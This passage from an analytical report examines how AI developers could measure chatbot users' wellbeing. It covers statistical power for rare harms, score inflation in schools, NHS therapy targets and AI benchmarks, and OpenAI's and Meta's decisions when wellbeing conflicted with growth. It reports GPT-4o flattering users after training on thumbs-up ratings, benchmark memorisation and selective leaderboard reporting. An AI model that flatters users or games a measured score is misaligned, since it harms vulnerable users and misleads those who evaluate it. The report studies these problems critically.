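The loneliness result has the opposite problem, because the published estimate of 0.10 may well be larger than the true effect. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.3, and repeated surveys made it more precise than that. Even so, only estimates of about 0.09 or more could reach significance, and the published one is only just above that. If the true effect were 0.05, about one in five such trials would produce a significant result, and every significant estimate would be nearly twice the true effect or more.

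### Harm to very few people

From an analysis of conversations, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which would make these groups about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates suggest that a vulnerable group can be a very small share of users and still include many people. They don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, and many of these people would presumably have been ill without it.

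If a new version lowered wellbeing by one standard deviation for 0.15% of users, instead of the 2% in the earlier example, average wellbeing would fall by 0.0015 standard deviations. The developer would need about 7 million survey answers in each group to detect that drop, and 32 million if the harm affected 0.07% of users.

Even a survey that large could produce the wrong result if response rates differ between the groups being compared. If people who ignore the survey are 0.3 standard deviations worse off than those who answer, a difference of half a percentage point in response rates would shift the comparison by 0.0015 standard deviations. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, response rates differed by almost 12 percentage points.

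An average wellbeing score can therefore look healthy even when a new version seriously harms more than a million people, and so can an average approval rating. A developer can survey the people most at risk and also count those who are doing very badly. The table compares these methods for harm to 0.15% of users, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Size of the harm | What the developer compares | Users needed per group |
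|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | Average score of all users | 7 million |
| 1 standard deviation | Share of users more than 2 standard deviations below average | 8.4 million |
| 3 standard deviations | Average score of all users | 780,000 |
| 3 standard deviations | Share of users more than 3 standard deviations below average | 48,000 |
| 1 standard deviation | Average score in a high-risk 1% of users that includes everyone harmed | 700 |

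Counting very low scores helps only when the harm is severe. A person whose score drops by one standard deviation usually stays within the normal range and is hard to distinguish from someone having a bad month. A drop of three standard deviations puts about half of those harmed below a score that hardly anyone else reaches. In the trial with 48,000 users per group, about 65 people would score that low with the old version and 101 with the new one.

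A five-point scale may not go low enough to record such scores, so clinical measures are more suitable. Luettgau and colleagues planned to count people whose mental health crossed a clinical threshold or worsened by more than measurement error could explain. A developer could do the same with the PHQ-9 and report both the average score and the number of users who develop serious symptoms.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individual participants by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at leaving it rose or fell over the month. They found that 23% came to like the model less but felt sadder about leaving it, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern, yet average emotional health was the same in the warm and cold groups. This is good evidence that tracking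 individual changes can detect effects that averages miss, although the pattern is not a diagnosis, and a trial of 2,000 people could find it only because it was so common.

Surveying a high-risk group saves the most if the developer can identify one, and the OpenAI and MIT research gives some reason to think it can. Even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group had many emotional conversations, and these people were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI notes that platform-wide averages may hide effects on such a group. To find 700 people in the most vulnerable 1%, a developer would have to screen about 70,000. If its screening questions missed half of those who would be harmed, it would need 2,800 high-risk users per group instead of 700, and would have to screen 280,000.

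The developer has to define the group before the trial starts. If it waits and compares the heaviest users of each version, the new version may have changed who uses it heavily, so the two groups may not be comparable. The developer also has to limit the number of groups. With twenty separate groups and no real effect in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.

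Comparing groups can also help find the cause of a problem. Anthropic found in spring 2026 that Claude had given clearly sycophantic replies in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's. A single rate for all users would not have shown this gap, much of which came from differences in what women and men talked about. By September, the rates had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, a drop Anthropic attributes partly to its work on sycophancy.

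For the rarest harms, a developer could compare how often conversations with each version contain signs of a crisis. This comparison needs no survey answers, so it can include every user in the trial. To detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% in the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, the developer would need about 1.2 million users per group, which is feasible for ChatGPT. But as with other transcript measures, the count would also fall if the new version made users less willing to talk about their delusions, so the developer would also need to follow up with some users outside the chat.

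## How long watched measures stayed accurate in schools, health services and AI benchmarks

A questionnaire that detects harm in its first trial may stop detecting it after product teams have watched the results for a few years. Nobody has measured how long this takes for a wellbeing survey of AI users. The best evidence comes from school tests, a national therapy program and AI benchmarks, where people watched a score for years and someone later checked it against another measure.

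### A school district changes its test

In the 1980s, many American states and districts began to judge schools by students' test scores, and the scores went up. Researchers can check whether students learned more by giving some of them a second test on the same subject, one that nobody has prepared them for. Students who know the subject should do about equally well on both.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tried this with third graders in a large, poor urban district that published each school's results. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another. It reported scores in grade equivalents, where 3.7 was the national average for a third grader in spring and 0.1 stood for one month of school.

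In math, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986 and 3.7 on the new one in 1987. Scores on the new test then rose, especially in the first year, and reached 4.3 by 1990, slightly above the 1986 score. That year the researchers also gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools, and the median was 3.83. Students had improved on the new test but become worse at the old one, which their teachers no longer prepared them for.

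Part of the drop in 1987 came from the new test's more recent and tougher national norms. The researchers therefore also scored the 1990 results on the old test against norms from about the same time as the new test's, which lowered the median to 3.7. The district had also scored 3.7 on the new test in 1987, when that test was unfamiliar. This suggests that the six-month gain on the new test between 1987 and 1990 was almost entirely specific to that test.

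The researchers checked whether students had made less effort on a test that didn't count by giving about 135 students a parallel form of the new test, with different questions in the same style. Their scores were within a month of their official ones, so they seem to have tried. But the researchers also built a test that covered the same content in other formats, including open-ended questions. Math scores on it were seven months lower than on the district's test, even after the researchers adjusted for its difficulty. Changing the format revealed inflation that new questions in the same style had not, so a developer that rewords its loneliness questions every year could also miss score inflation.

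Reading scores followed a different course, falling by eight months when the test changed and regaining only one of those months by 1990. At that point, the median student did about as well on the old test as on the new one. Over the same three years, the same pressure had inflated math scores much more clearly than reading scores.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, criticizes this evidence for coming from an unidentified district and unidentified tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality because the study was politically risky, and another district withdrew over that risk weeks before testing. The objection is fair, since nobody can repeat the study. State tests allow a more open comparison.

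### Kentucky and Texas

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students in reading, math and other subjects. Schools have little reason to prepare for it because no school receives a score, each student answers only some of the questions, and outsiders usually run the session. Researchers can therefore use it to audit the tests that states use to judge their schools.

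RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* did this for Kentucky, which began rewarding and punishing schools for their results in the early 1990s. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) did it for Texas, where students had to pass the state test to graduate and the scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The table gives gains in standard deviations.

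| Fourth graders | Years | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, reading | 1992–94 | about 0.75 | about 0 |
| Kentucky, math | 1992–96 | about 0.6 | about 0.2 |
| Texas, reading, white students | 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Texas, reading, black and Hispanic students | 1994–98 | up to 0.49 | 0.15 |

Kentucky's teachers also attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills, according to a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*.

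Some of the improvement was real. In math, Texas fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, though they gained even more on the state test. The two tests differ in content, so a gap between them doesn't prove that the state's scores are wrong. But Klein and colleagues question whether reading and math in Texas could be very different from reading and math in the rest of the country.

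If the gap in Texas reading grew evenly, it widened by about 0.045 standard deviations a year for white students and by up to 0.085 for other students. In the trials discussed earlier, a developer would look for wellbeing effects of about 0.05. At the Texas rate, one year of score inflation could be as large as the effect the survey was meant to detect.

Score inflation also distorted comparisons between groups. In Texas, the gap between black and white students' scores was about one standard deviation on NAEP and had grown slightly, while on the state test it was about half as large and shrinking fast. Klein and colleagues think that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent the most time on test preparation, though some of the narrowing could have come from high scorers reaching the maximum score on an easy test.

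The most worrying result for a developer comes from a smaller study in the same report. About 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools took the state test and three others. Individual students' scores on the state math test had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on another math test. For school averages, the correlation was 0.02, although school averages on the three outside tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. The state test still distinguished strong students from weak ones, but it no longer showed which schools taught math well.

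A developer compares versions of an assistant by their average scores, much as schools are compared. A loneliness survey could therefore still be useful for finding lonely users after it had stopped being useful for finding the version that made them lonely. A routine check that individual users' survey scores still correlate with clinical interviews would not reveal the problem. However, the sample was small, with twenty schools from one part of Texas, and the researchers were reluctant to generalize from it.

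Texas wrote a new test every year, but the content and format stayed very similar, and the state published the old questions. As in the 1991 study, new questions were not enough to keep scores accurate. Klein and colleagues recommended periodic "audit testing" with outside tests. They also recommended separate measures for judging students and schools, much as Neal later proposed.

### A recovery target for therapy

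NHS Talking Therapies, a program run by England's National Health Service (NHS), measures its success with questionnaires much like those a developer might use. It began in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies and treats adults with depression or anxiety, mainly through cognitive behavioral therapy. At every session, it asks patients to complete the PHQ-9 and a seven-question anxiety scale, the GAD-7, though some patients with specific anxiety disorders complete a different anxiety scale. Patients count as recovered if they start at or above the clinical cutoff on at least one scale (10 on the PHQ-9, 8 on the GAD-7) and finish below it on both. The recovery rate covers patients who had at least two sessions.

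The program's target was for 50% of these patients to recover. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *The IAPT Manual* describes this as an ambitious attempt to match the results of clinical trials. The program first met the target over a full year in 2017/18, with a rate of 51%, according to Pulse's *NHS claims IAPT programme had over 50% ‘recovery’ rate last year*. This was 8 percentage points higher than in 2012/13. The rate was 50.2% in 2021/22. It was 51.2% in March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors* (2026).

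The rate rose until it reached the target and then barely moved. Services could have been doing just enough to meet the target, or they could have reached the limit of what these therapies can do, since the target was based on trial results.

Small improvements near the recovery cutoff inflate the rate only slightly, although services could exploit the cutoff by concentrating on patients close to it. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* points out that a patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 10 to 9 can count as recovered, while one whose score falls from 21 to 11 can't. NHS England also publishes a stricter rate, reliable recovery, which requires a drop larger than the scales' measurement error. In March 2026, 26,713 of the 28,245 patients who recovered also met this standard, so only about 5% of the recoveries were too small to be reliable.

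Patients who leave early make a bigger difference to the recovery rate. PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reports that 1.24 million people entered treatment in 2021/22 and 688,000 finished a course. The recovery rate was 50.2% among those who finished, but would be roughly 28% among all who entered if nobody else recovered. This is a pessimistic limit, since some people leave after one session because they feel better or needed only advice. However, the NHS told PoliticsHome that most people who don't complete a course have more serious problems, and services don't have to follow up anyone after treatment.

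The Independent reported a 2019 survey by the researcher Elizabeth Cotton in which 41% of 650 employees of the program said someone had asked them to manipulate data. The NHS replied that patients record their views when therapists are not present, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims* (2021). The survey is good reason to suspect manipulation in some places, but it can't show how much any manipulation changed the national rate.

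A separate target for waiting times shows how services can adapt their work to a measure. Three-quarters of patients are supposed to start treatment within six weeks, and in 2021/22 over 91% did. Patients waited an average of 21 days for their first treatment session, then another 50 days for the second. Welsby, who worked as a therapist in the program, writes in *Can we talk about Talking Therapies?* (2023) that many services recorded the initial assessment as treatment, which made the wait look shorter. She also describes services sending people with severe symptoms to brief, low-intensity therapy because its waiting list was shorter. If this practice was common, the target made care worse for some patients, as Campbell's law predicts.

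### Interviews that found far fewer recoveries

The recovery rate in Scott (2018), *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT)*, differs most sharply from the official rate. Scott, a psychologist who served as an expert witness in court, interviewed 90 people from the northwest of England who had been referred to the program. He used a structured diagnostic interview that covers each symptom of a disorder in turn, and concluded that 9.2% had recovered.

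These people were very unlike the program's usual patients. All had made a personal injury claim, after accidents ranging from slips to serious car crashes, and 36 had post-traumatic stress disorder. Claimants may have a reason to appear unwell, but Scott found no signs of faking. Recovery was about equally rare among people treated before their claim, though there were only 23 of them. Twenty-six of the 90 had attended fewer than two sessions, so the official recovery rate would have excluded them. If everyone who recovered was among the 62 people known to have had at least two sessions, the recovery rate in that group was about 11%.

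The program's own questionnaires also showed few recoveries in this sample. Scott had complete scores for 25 people who had met the definition of a clinical case, and only 6 (24%) recovered by the official rule. A good part of the gap between 9.2% and the official rate at the time, over 40%, must therefore come from who these people were rather than from the questionnaires. The 24% figure is imprecise because the sample is so small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 43%.

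The study leaves real doubt about whether a low questionnaire score means that someone is well. But Scott assessed people only once, so the study can't show whether the target made the questionnaires less accurate. Diagnostic interviews might have found fewer recoveries than the PHQ-9 even before there was a target. Measuring score inflation would have required interviewing a random sample of patients every year from the start.

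### Evidence that publishing outcomes helped

The program's defenders argue that open results improved care. Before it began, a national survey of services found that only 38% of patients had their symptoms assessed at both the start and end of treatment, and those with missing scores tended to do worse. By assessing symptoms at every session, the program gets both scores for 98% of patients who finish a course. This removes a large source of error that a developer with a 28% response rate still has.

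Clark, Canvin and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, used the published results to study why some of England's 211 local services did better than others. Services with shorter waits, fewer missed appointments and more sessions per patient had higher recovery rates. When services improved on these features from year to year, their results tended to improve too. Together with local deprivation, these features explained 33% of the variation in how much services' improvement rates changed and 22% for recovery rates.

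Saunders, Cape and colleagues (2020), in *Improvement in IAPT outcomes over time*, found similar changes in seven London services that treated 87,963 people between 2012 and 2019. As recovery rates rose, patients missed fewer appointments and had slightly more sessions, closer together. The share of patients without a recorded diagnosis also fell, from about 45% to under 10%, but after adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that having a recorded diagnosis made no clear difference to recovery.

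So part of the rise in the official rate was probably real. But both studies measure success with the same questionnaires as the target, and neither includes a comparison with services that kept their results private. Clark and colleagues include two of the program's founders, David Clark and Richard Layard, though the data are public and others can repeat the analysis.

Tax records provide a check that therapists can't influence. *The impact of NHS Talking Therapies on monthly employee pay* (Office for National Statistics, 2024) followed 842,127 people referred between 2016 and 2020. The chance of having a paid job rose by up to 1.0 percentage point among those who completed treatment and whose symptom scores improved, and fell by up to 0.8 points among those whose scores stayed the same or got worse.

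The scores were therefore still related to something outside the questionnaires around the time the program reached its target. This was not an experiment, so getting a job may have relieved some people's depression. The comparison also can't rule out score inflation, because scores can rise too much for everyone and still distinguish people who are better from people who are not. A more direct test would be whether an apparent recovery went with a smaller gain in employment in later years than in earlier ones.

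### Image and math benchmarks

AI researchers have reused some test sets for a decade or more, and they can audit these sets by writing new questions using the original method. Two large studies from 2019 support Blum and Hardt's idea that careful analysts rarely overfit to a reused test set.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled photos. Models were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 photos and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet photos. But they ranked in nearly the same order, and models that did better on the old photos usually improved even more on the new ones. If researchers had been overfitting to the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. A 2020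 analysis by Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new photos were selected.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues also compared public leaderboard scores from 120 Kaggle competitions with scores on data hidden until the end. They found little overfitting in most of the competitions. Kaggle awards prizes by the hidden scores, so participants gained nothing by overfitting to the public leaderboard. A product team whose bonus depends on a survey it can see, however, can gain by raising the survey score without improving wellbeing.

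Language models brought a new problem, because the text they learn from can include the test. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, came out in 2021. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 similar problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both sets. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops in score.

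A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Companies soon used it to advertise their models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, about eighteen months after its release. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, the company wrote that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original problems or solutions from memory. It had also audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers, so the benchmark failed partly for reasons unrelated to being watched.

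A benchmark with fresh questions every day can also mislead. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. The researchers also showed that training on Arena data could more than double a model's win rate on a related test. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

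The image benchmarks are the most reassuring of these cases, but also the least like a wellbeing survey. The correct label for a photo stays the same however many models are tested on it, but a user's answer about loneliness can change because of how the assistant has talked to them. A ranking of assistants by survey score therefore has no fixed set of correct answers behind it.

### Watching without a reward

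People who watch a measure may start to treat it as the goal, even if nobody is trying to cheat. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. A manager who wants users to have better friendships and sees a loneliness score every Monday may come to think the job is to lower the score. If someone then proposes a change that would lower the score by making users more cheerful, the manager may no longer notice that it doesn't address users' friendships.

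In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler had participants play managers carrying out a company's strategy. Participants paid on a single measure of the strategy were more likely than those paid on several to treat the measure as the strategy itself, which is called surrogation. In a later experiment, the same researchers found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy. In *Surrogation Fundamentals* (2022), Paul Black and colleagues found surrogation even when pay did not depend on the measure.

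Just watching a measure can therefore change how people make decisions, even within a single laboratory session. But these experiments involve invented companies and brief tasks, so they don't show how quickly a real score becomes inflated when the people watching it have nothing to gain. NAEP gives some reason for optimism, because researchers still treat it as the standard for checking state tests after decades of attention from politicians and newspapers. However, no teacher receives a NAEP score for their own class, so most of the people who watch the results can't change them. Staff who design an assistant and also see its wellbeing dashboard can change the results they watch.

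### How soon distortion appeared

| Measure | What depended on it | What people could see beforehand | New questions? | When a check found distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District math test | Schools' published results | Format and style | No | Within 3 years |
| Kentucky state test | Rewards and sanctions for schools | Format and some questions | Some | Within 2 years |
| Texas state test | Graduation, staff evaluations, some pay | Format and past questions | Every year | Within 4 years |
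| NAEP | Nothing for individual schools | Format and sample questions | Some | None established |
| Therapy recovery rate | National target | All questions | No | Never timed |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Researchers' reputations | All photos | No | Rankings held after 7 to 10 years |
| Kaggle competitions | Prizes, awarded on hidden data | Public scores only | No | Little in most contests |
| GSM8K | Publicity for models | All questions | No | Within 3 years, for some models |
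| Chatbot Arena | Publicity for models | Some past prompts and votes | Constantly | Within 2 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | Publicity for models | All problems | No | Within 18 months |

These times are upper limits, because a measure may have become inaccurate before anyone checked it. The district's math scores rose fastest in the first year after the test changed, so most of the inflation may have happened long before researchers checked the scores.

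Where a check found serious distortion, the people who could raise the score also had something to gain from raising it. No real-world case in the table separates the effect of watching a measure from the effect of rewarding it, so watching alone might have done the same damage more slowly. New questions gave little protection in Texas and on Chatbot Arena because people could prepare for the format or choose among many attempts. The effect of secrecy is harder to judge because few of these measures were kept very secret. NAEP and Kaggle's final scores were, but people also had little reason to cheat on them.

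A standard wellbeing questionnaire has fixed, public questions, like the therapy program's scales. If its results also decided bonuses or launches, a rough guess is that scores might become seriously inflated within two to four years. Inflation could come much faster because an assistant can change for all its users in a day, while teachers have months to prepare a class for a test. But a survey sent only every six months could slow it, because the team would have few chances to learn what changes the scores.

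A developer could measure the speed for itself by giving the watched questionnaire and a second, unwatched measure to a new sample of users each year. If the two have a correlation of 0.7, the difference between a person's two standardized scores has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the average gap has grown by δ since the year before, the developer needs

n = 2 × 0.6 × 2.8² / δ² ≈ 9.4 / δ²

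people in each year's sample. Inflation at the pace of reading scores in Kentucky, nearly 0.4 standard deviations a year, would show up with about 65 people. At the slower pace for white students in Texas, it would take about 4,600. The first sample has to come before any team sees the questionnaire's results. In the district that changed its test, nobody had done this for the old one, so the researchers could not tell how inflated its scores already were in 1986.

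## What companies did when wellbeing evidence conflicted with growth

An accurate wellbeing measure protects users only if the company acts on bad results, which can mean losing users or revenue. A company that wants to avoid this loss can overrule the evidence, adopt a weaker remedy, stop measuring, or make the score itself the target. The best-documented examples come from OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI published an account of one of its mistakes, and lawsuits and leaks have exposed many of Meta's internal decisions.

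### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, each trained slightly differently. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period.

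OpenAI said the changes involved user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data, and included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI gave the few versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety to some of its users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the Times.

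These results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the A/B tests partly measured the thumbs ratings that OpenAI had trained on. The return rate was a different measure, but flattery can raise it too. The offline tests of behavior also generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The remaining check was hands-on testing by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". According to the Times, members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and they opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says some testers felt the model was slightly off and some were more concerned about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the Times's sources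 are right, the company overruled a fairly specific objection.

OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, and it had published its trial with the MIT Media Lab that March. But the company did not include this research in its review of whether to launch a model. It was also not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, though it did look for fraud and foreign influence operations.

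OpenAI launched the update on April 24 and 25, and users complained about the flattery right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

That version, called GG, dated from late March and had a milder form of the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI went back to GG anyway to keep its gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to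 a hospital and three who died. These cases can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or which version was responsible.

OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call. This makes the update the clearest example of a company overruling a warning, but the warning came from staff judgment, not from a wellbeing measure. A survey of users' lives three months later could not have stopped HH, which lasted less than a week, though a set of test questions about sycophancy could have done so within hours. A slow survey would have been more useful for GG, which stayed in use after the public complaints about HH had died down.

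After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's personality and behavior block a launch, even if they were based on staff impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch reviews. The promise directly addressed the mistake, but OpenAI would still decide how serious a concern had to be to block a launch.

### Growth goals after the rollback

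Many users disliked GPT-5 because it seemed colder, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again.

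In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the Wall Street Journal reported (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). A fuller text of the article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), explains how these signals had affected GPT-4o.

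ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day and recorded which one they chose. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The method also increased daily users, a rise that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. People who worked on the model told the Journal that some staff had warned that relying too much on users' choices could make it unsafe.

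One of these people described the method as training a model to share users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons and then maximizing the score. This is the same procedure as in the reward-model experiments, and it carries the same risk of overoptimization. LM Arena was a weak check on this method because it used nearly the same kind of comparison. In his memo, Altman nevertheless gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example of what OpenAI should achieve by making better use of user signals.

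Neither memo proves that OpenAI sacrificed wellbeing for growth, because the company also planned faster answers and better images, which can attract users. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. But a team with a goal of 5% more daily users has a reason to prefer a warmer model, and neither newspaper reported a wellbeing goal that could have offset that reason.

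OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told the Times that the company wants to help users thrive and watches whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning is some evidence of usefulness, but people who depend on ChatGPT for company also return. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would need information about users' lives that its usage data doesn't contain.

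In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it did slightly worse than the previous month's model on the company's offline mental health test. OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card, a safety report published with a release. The new model still did better than the August version, and a drop this small may not matter. But the release shows that a lower score on this test doesn't automatically block a launch.

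Commercial pressure continued in 2026. OpenAI had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and fell short of several monthly sales targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company also expanded its safety testing. It reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that it trained the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six tests of behavior toward teenagers, including one on emotional reliance.

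These tests still grade the model's answers. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi objected that OpenAI's mental health tests of an earlier model checked only whether an answer broke the company's policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. The objection also applies to the teen tests, which score how well answers follow OpenAI's standards for teenagers.

In 2026, OpenAI also gave ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context so that it could recognize risks that become clear only over time. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. Safety and user approval therefore didn't conflict, so this case can't show what OpenAI would have done if users had preferred the less safe answers.

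In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for different age groups, including parental controls and break reminders. The lawsuits could eventually make internal documents public, as earlier lawsuits did at Meta.

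### Weaker remedies at Facebook and Instagram

Companies can also accept unwelcome evidence but act on it only as far as growth allows. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel, The New York Times, 2020) describes how Facebook did this with a survey. The company had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world".

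Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts lower in people's feeds. In a first test, users saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent on Facebook, and the company approved it.

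The survey asked about posts, not users' lives, so it was not strictly a wellbeing measure. But the case is relevant to the choice between training on a measure and holding it out. Facebook had already put predictions of users' answers into the system that ranked its feed. This did not guarantee the answers much influence, because the company could still reduce their weight. In effect, it treated the number of visits as a limit and reduced harmful posts only as far as that limit allowed. A developer that trained an assistant on a wellbeing survey could likewise reduce the survey's weight in the reward.

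Instagram, which Meta also owns, had a tool called Take a Break that suggested a ten-minute pause once a session had passed a set length, but users had to switch it on, and hardly anyone did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, recounts the testimony of George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023. He told a jury in Oakland in August 2026 that about two in every thousand teenage users took up such features. Instagram rejected a proposal to switch the reminder on by default because it expected the change to hurt the app's core metrics.

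Volichenko also explained that if a safety feature caused a large drop in those metrics, several levels of managers would have had to report the drop upward and justify it. The proposal could fail without anyone opposing teenagers' wellbeing, because managers had to answer for those metrics but not for any measure of wellbeing.

A default setting would have reached up to 500 times as many teenagers, though many would have turned it off. The low uptake also made it almost impossible to find out whether the tool worked. If a reminder improved wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations for each teenager who used it, and two in a thousand used it, the average would rise by 0.0002 standard deviations. A trial would need about 390 million people in each group to detect this, according to the formula for comparing two versions of an assistant.

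Instagram had published a more flattering figure when it launched the tool in December 2021. Its head, Adam Mosseri, announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Both figures can be correct, since Mosseri's covers only the few teenagers who chose the tool and the other covers all teenage users. At the trial, Mosseri defended Instagram's safety record and objected to the emphasis on low usage, according to the Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026).

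Another former employee, Arturo Béjar, testified that Meta's culture put user numbers above child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Volichenko's account is better evidence here because it concerns a particular decision and the reason for it. Meta and states reached a settlement that August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), but a settlement doesn't establish which witnesses were right.

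OpenAI was slow to adopt a similar remedy. After its trial with MIT linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes, safety researchers considered encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues' doubts had some basis, since the trial couldn't show that long use caused harm. But a break reminder takes little work to add and is easy to remove, so OpenAI could reasonably have tried it on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a model.

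### The study that Meta ended

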